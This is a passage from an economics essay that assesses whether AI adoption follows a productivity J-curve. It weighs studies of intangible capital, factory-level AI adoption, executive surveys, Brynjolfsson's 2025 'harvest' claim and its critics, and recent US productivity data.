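A third approach infers hidden investment from how people and firms behave. McGrattan (2017), in *Intangible Capital and Measured Productivity*, notes that official statistics capture changes in working hours better than changes in total output, because GDP leaves out some intangible investment. If people work many more hours to build uncounted assets, measured TFP may hardly move during a boom. McGrattan and Edward Prescott had applied this idea to the 1990s in a 2010 paper. A standard growth model predicts a weak US economy for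 that decade, but adding uncounted investment allowed them to account for the boom. This supports the timing of the software estimates, which also show the largest understatement of growth in the late 1990s. The result depends on the model correctly describing how people choose their working hours.

### Intangibles that lower actual productivity

All these methods treat intangible capital as a distortion of measured productivity, but it may also reduce actual productivity. In *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications*, Chiavari and Goraya (2025) study listed US firms from 1980 to 2015. Their measure includes research and the intangible assets on company balance sheets, so it mostly covers recorded capital. They estimate that intangible capital's share in production rose from 3 to 10 percent.

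Firms tend to build intangible capital in bursts. Years in which a firm's investment rate exceeds 20 percent are about three times as common for intangible as for tangible capital. Chiavari and Goraya infer that intangible capital is expensive to adjust, with a large fixed cost each time. In their model, these costs keep small firms from growing, weaken the link between a firm's productivity and its size, and lower aggregate productivity, even though every firm makes the best choice available to it.

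The disagreement with the J-curve is partly about how to treat overheads, a single line in company accounts. Chiavari and Goraya include adjustment costs in overheads, which firms do not recover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues convert the same overheads into a stock of organisational capital and count adjustment costs as a kind of intangible asset.

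## Whether AI is following the curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first applied the J-curve to AI in a rough calculation for 2017. US GDP grew 2.17 percent a year from 2010 to 2017, compared with 2.72 percent from 2000 to 2007. In a $19.5 trillion economy, that shortfall of 0.55 percentage points comes to $107 billion. Companies had invested an estimated $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so hidden investment of $2.70 to $4.10 for each of those dollars would account for the shortfall. The researchers considered this plausible, given the earlier estimates for computer capital.

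The calculation treats a shortfall in growth as a shortfall in the level of output. A steady $107 billion a year of hidden investment would lower measured growth only in the first year. To take 0.55 points off growth in each of the eight years, hidden investment would have needed to rise by about $107 billion each year, reaching roughly $850 billion a year by 2017. That is 22 to 33 times the estimated spending on AI. Even an intangible multiplier of 10 would give at most about $350 billion. The spending estimate, from a 2017 McKinsey report, also covered the whole world, so the hidden investment needed per dollar of US spending was even higher.

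Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to account for much of the productivity slowdown before 2017, when firms were spending far less on it. They concluded that its effects on measured productivity were "small but growing".

### Early losses in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, looked for a J-curve inside manufacturing firms. Its main source is a mandatory Census Bureau survey of factories in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. "AI" here means things like machine vision for quality control and software that predicts when equipment will fail. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any of it. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

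They scored each plant on how intensively it used AI, then estimated the effect of a higher score on TFP in three ways. Among plants with similar size, equipment, management and other digital technology, a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.33 percent lower TFP. Comparing each firm with itself over time gave a loss of about 2 percent for the same difference in score.

The third method gave a loss of 44 percent. It relies on whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants without this barrier used more AI, and the method assumes that the manager's answer is related to productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills, about 3 percent of the sample. These plants tended to have less digitised information than average, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard a loss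 of this size as typical. An April 2025 version of the study put the loss at about 60 percentage points. The later draft reports a coefficient of −0.587 in logarithms, which converts to 44 percent, so the two figures probably differ mainly in how the estimate is presented.

Firms that were using AI by 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and labour productivity from then until 2021. This comparison includes only firms that survived, so it leaves out any that failed partly because of AI. The data also do not record when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot show how long the dip lasts.

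Older plants lost the most. By the third method, those at least 25 years old lost 68 percent of their TFP. Many had stopped using management practices that once worked well, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about half of the older plants' loss (the April version said a third). Firms trying to expand into new markets lost less.

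McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)". Unfinished goods piled up at plants that adopted AI, which suggests that production really was disrupted. The study is therefore evidence of a J-curve in firms' performance, but it does not estimate the error in national productivity statistics.

The abandoned management practices complicate this distinction, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues would count them as hidden capital. When a plant loses these practices, its output really falls, but growth accounting that included hidden capital would attribute the fall to a smaller input instead of lower TFP. On that view, some of the measured TFP loss is a statistical error, but one that comes from destroying an old hidden asset, whereas the usual J-curve dip comes from building a new one.

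### What executives report

Most firms have noticed neither a dip nor a gain in productivity from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Central banks and a university asked firms the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. About 70 percent of the firms were using AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

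A firm undergoing a costly reorganisation should report lower productivity, at least if its executives judge by recorded output. Reports of no effect are more likely to come from firms that have bought AI tools and changed little else. These firms have made little unmeasured investment, so they have no dip in productivity to recover from and little later gain to expect. Executives may also miss a 1 percent change in either direction.

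A smaller survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives, gave a more favourable result. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) finds that AI has already raised labour productivity, most of all in finance and high-skill services. The gains came mainly from higher TFP rather than extra equipment. However, the study measures TFP by revenue, which also rises when a firm charges more for what it sells.

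### The claim that a harvest has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he based this argument on new employment figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent. When output grows much faster than employment, productivity rises. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade, and wrote that "we are now transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase".

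The revision to employment explains only a small part of the 1.3-point rise in productivity growth. It removed 403,000 jobs, about 0.25 percent of all US payroll jobs, which raises output per worker by about a quarter of a percent. The estimate also relied on a forecast for the fourth quarter. If annualised growth in that quarter turned out two points below the forecast, output at the end of the year would be about half a percent lower.

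Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in the same week that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Slok saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies other than the biggest technology firms, and was unsure whether a J-curve explained this. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that spending on AI infrastructure could account for the GDP growth. It also noted that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Brynjolfsson had cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

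Firms may also have hired few workers because few were available. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) pointed out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that the labour force had barely grown in 2025 either. Output per hour can still rise in that case because each worker has more equipment to use, but such a rise is not evidence that AI replaced workers.

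### Productivity growth since 2023

The J-curve concerns TFP, while Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent is labour productivity. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, compare the two using estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco:

| Average growth per year | Full history | Last ten years | Since early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.31% | 2.15% | 2.85% |
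| TFP | 1.21% | 1.09% | 1.58% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 1.24% | 1.11% | 1.16% |

The last row removes the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder, which they tend to do when demand is strong. Labour productivity has grown 0.70 points a year faster since early 2023 than over the last ten years. About 0.44 points of that comes from higher utilisation and 0.21 points from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce. The remaining 0.05 points is faster underlying TFP growth. The business cycle therefore explains more of the improvement than efficiency gains do, though the adjustment for utilisation is itself an estimate.

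The table also weakens the comparison behind the harvest claim. A rate of 2.7 percent is nearly double 1.4 percent, but only about a quarter higher than the table's ten-year average of 2.15 percent. However, the San Francisco figures use a different measure of output, and their ten years include the recent fast growth.

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and they think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

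Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated in July 2026 that US labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, as Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"). He estimated that AI had contributed perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total, or less than 0.1 points a year. He was cautiously optimistic and expected growth to settle at around 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

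By November, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, believed that AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly, but called the signs "debatable and not large". This was more guarded than in July, when Furman had no doubt that AI had helped, but the estimated effect was small both times. In November, BLS reported that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. This matches the average Furman gave for the period since 2019 and is below Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025, so the acceleration had not continued.

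Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more pessimistic. He says in Feng's article that TFP did not drive the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and was falling in 2026. Falling TFP would be hard to reconcile with a harvest. It could indicate the early dip of a J-curve, or that AI was making little difference.

The figures favour Brynjolfsson in a public bet with Robert Gordon, an economist who expects slow growth to continue. Brynjolfsson wins if US nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. If growth has averaged 2.1 percent so far, he needs about 1.3 percent a year for the rest of the decade. But the bet counts labour productivity growth from every cause, and almost three of its ten years had passed before ChatGPT was released.

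### A harvest during an investment boom

If the US entered the harvest phase of the J-curve model in 2025, true TFP growth was lower than the official rate, and part of the improvement Brynjolfsson welcomed was a return on unmeasured assets.

The harvest phase of the J-curve normally begins when unmeasured investment slows relative to the stock of unmeasured capital, but spending on AI was still growing. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice that in 2026. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), also described AI investment as still rising in early 2026.

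This boom does not by itself refute the harvest claim, because most of the money goes into data centres. Statisticians already count the buildings and chips as investment, so this spending does not cause output to be understated. The hidden investment is mostly at the firms that use AI, where staff learn the tools, reorganise their work and check the results. Nobody measures that investment directly, and it could have slowed while technology firms were building more data centres than ever.

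The method that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for software would not allow for this, because it assumes a fixed amount of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. Applied to AI, it would imply that hidden investment doubles along with capital spending in 2026. Official figures would then understate growth, as they do in the early stage of the curve.

Suppose hidden AI investment is 1 percent of true output and grows by 50 percent in a year, while measured TFP grows by 1.5 percent. Leaving this investment out of output lowers measured growth by about 0.49 points. If the hidden stock grows by 40 percent, it has to earn about 1.2 percent of measured output to cancel that error. That is more than firms invest in it that year, and such a return is unlikely because most of the stock would be only a year or two old. In the model, a harvest can happen while hidden investment is growing rapidly,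 but only if the early projects were extremely profitable.

Brynjolfsson may have meant something weaker. The op-ed describes the harvest as the point when earlier efforts start to appear as measurable output, which requires only that measured growth recover. If the official rate goes from half a point too low to a quarter of a point too low, it rises by a quarter of a point even when true growth is unchanged. The economy would then be further along the J-curve, but still in the phase when official figures understate productivity growth.

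Some industries may also be further along the curve than others. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. However, this sector also sells AI, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI model producers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the gain may therefore come from high demand for AI products rather than from using AI.

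Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not adopted it on any significant scale. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. National figures combine all three, so the first group's losses can hide the third group's gains.

The Decoder's objection about infrastructure spending has limited force. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent. Unemployment is also about 0.3 percentage points lower as a result, so part of the extra output comes from more work rather than higher output per hour. Strong demand can still raise productivity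 temporarily by keeping staff and machines busier, which is consistent with the rise in utilisation since 2023.

### The case for an early phase

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan interpret the same data as the start of a J-curve. Investment in AI has surged since late 2022, while TFP growth adjusted for utilisation has stayed close to its historical average. In their paper, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, they build the J-curve into a model of the whole economy to study interest-rate policy.

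In the model, a new technology raises the productivity firms could achieve, but they gain little until they have built the intangible capital to use it. Measured TFP dips while they move workers and equipment into building this capital, which isn't counted as output, then rises as the capital accumulates.

When the achievable level of TFP jumps by 1 percent, intangible investment immediately rises by about 7 percent and measured TFP falls by about 0.4 percent. The size of the fall depends on how much firms were already investing. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan set spending on training and organisation building at 5 percent of GDP, so a 7 percent increase equals 0.35 percent of GDP, close to the drop in TFP. Hours worked rise by 1.4 percent, and inflation rises too, because people earn and spend more before the new technology has made production more efficient.

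The model shows that a J-curve of this kind could happen, but it is not independent evidence that one is under way. The dip results from slow adoption and from Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's assumption that the technology is almost useless without intangible capital. Their evidence from bank loans shows that firms supplying the AI boom with computing hardware and digital services kept borrowing to invest as interest rates rose, but it provides little information about retraining and reorganisation among those firms' customers.

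The data do not clearly show the dip either. During a dip, measured TFP should fall or grow more slowly than usual, but its adjusted growth since early 2023 is 1.16 percent, slightly above the ten-year average. Early gains from AI or other sources could be offsetting a dip, but one would also expect this figure if AI had so far had almost no effect on productivity.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also model an AI bubble, in which firms build intangible capital for an advance that never comes. Once firms realise this, they cut investment, employment falls and the economy slumps. During the boom, the hidden investment looks much the same as it would before a real advance.
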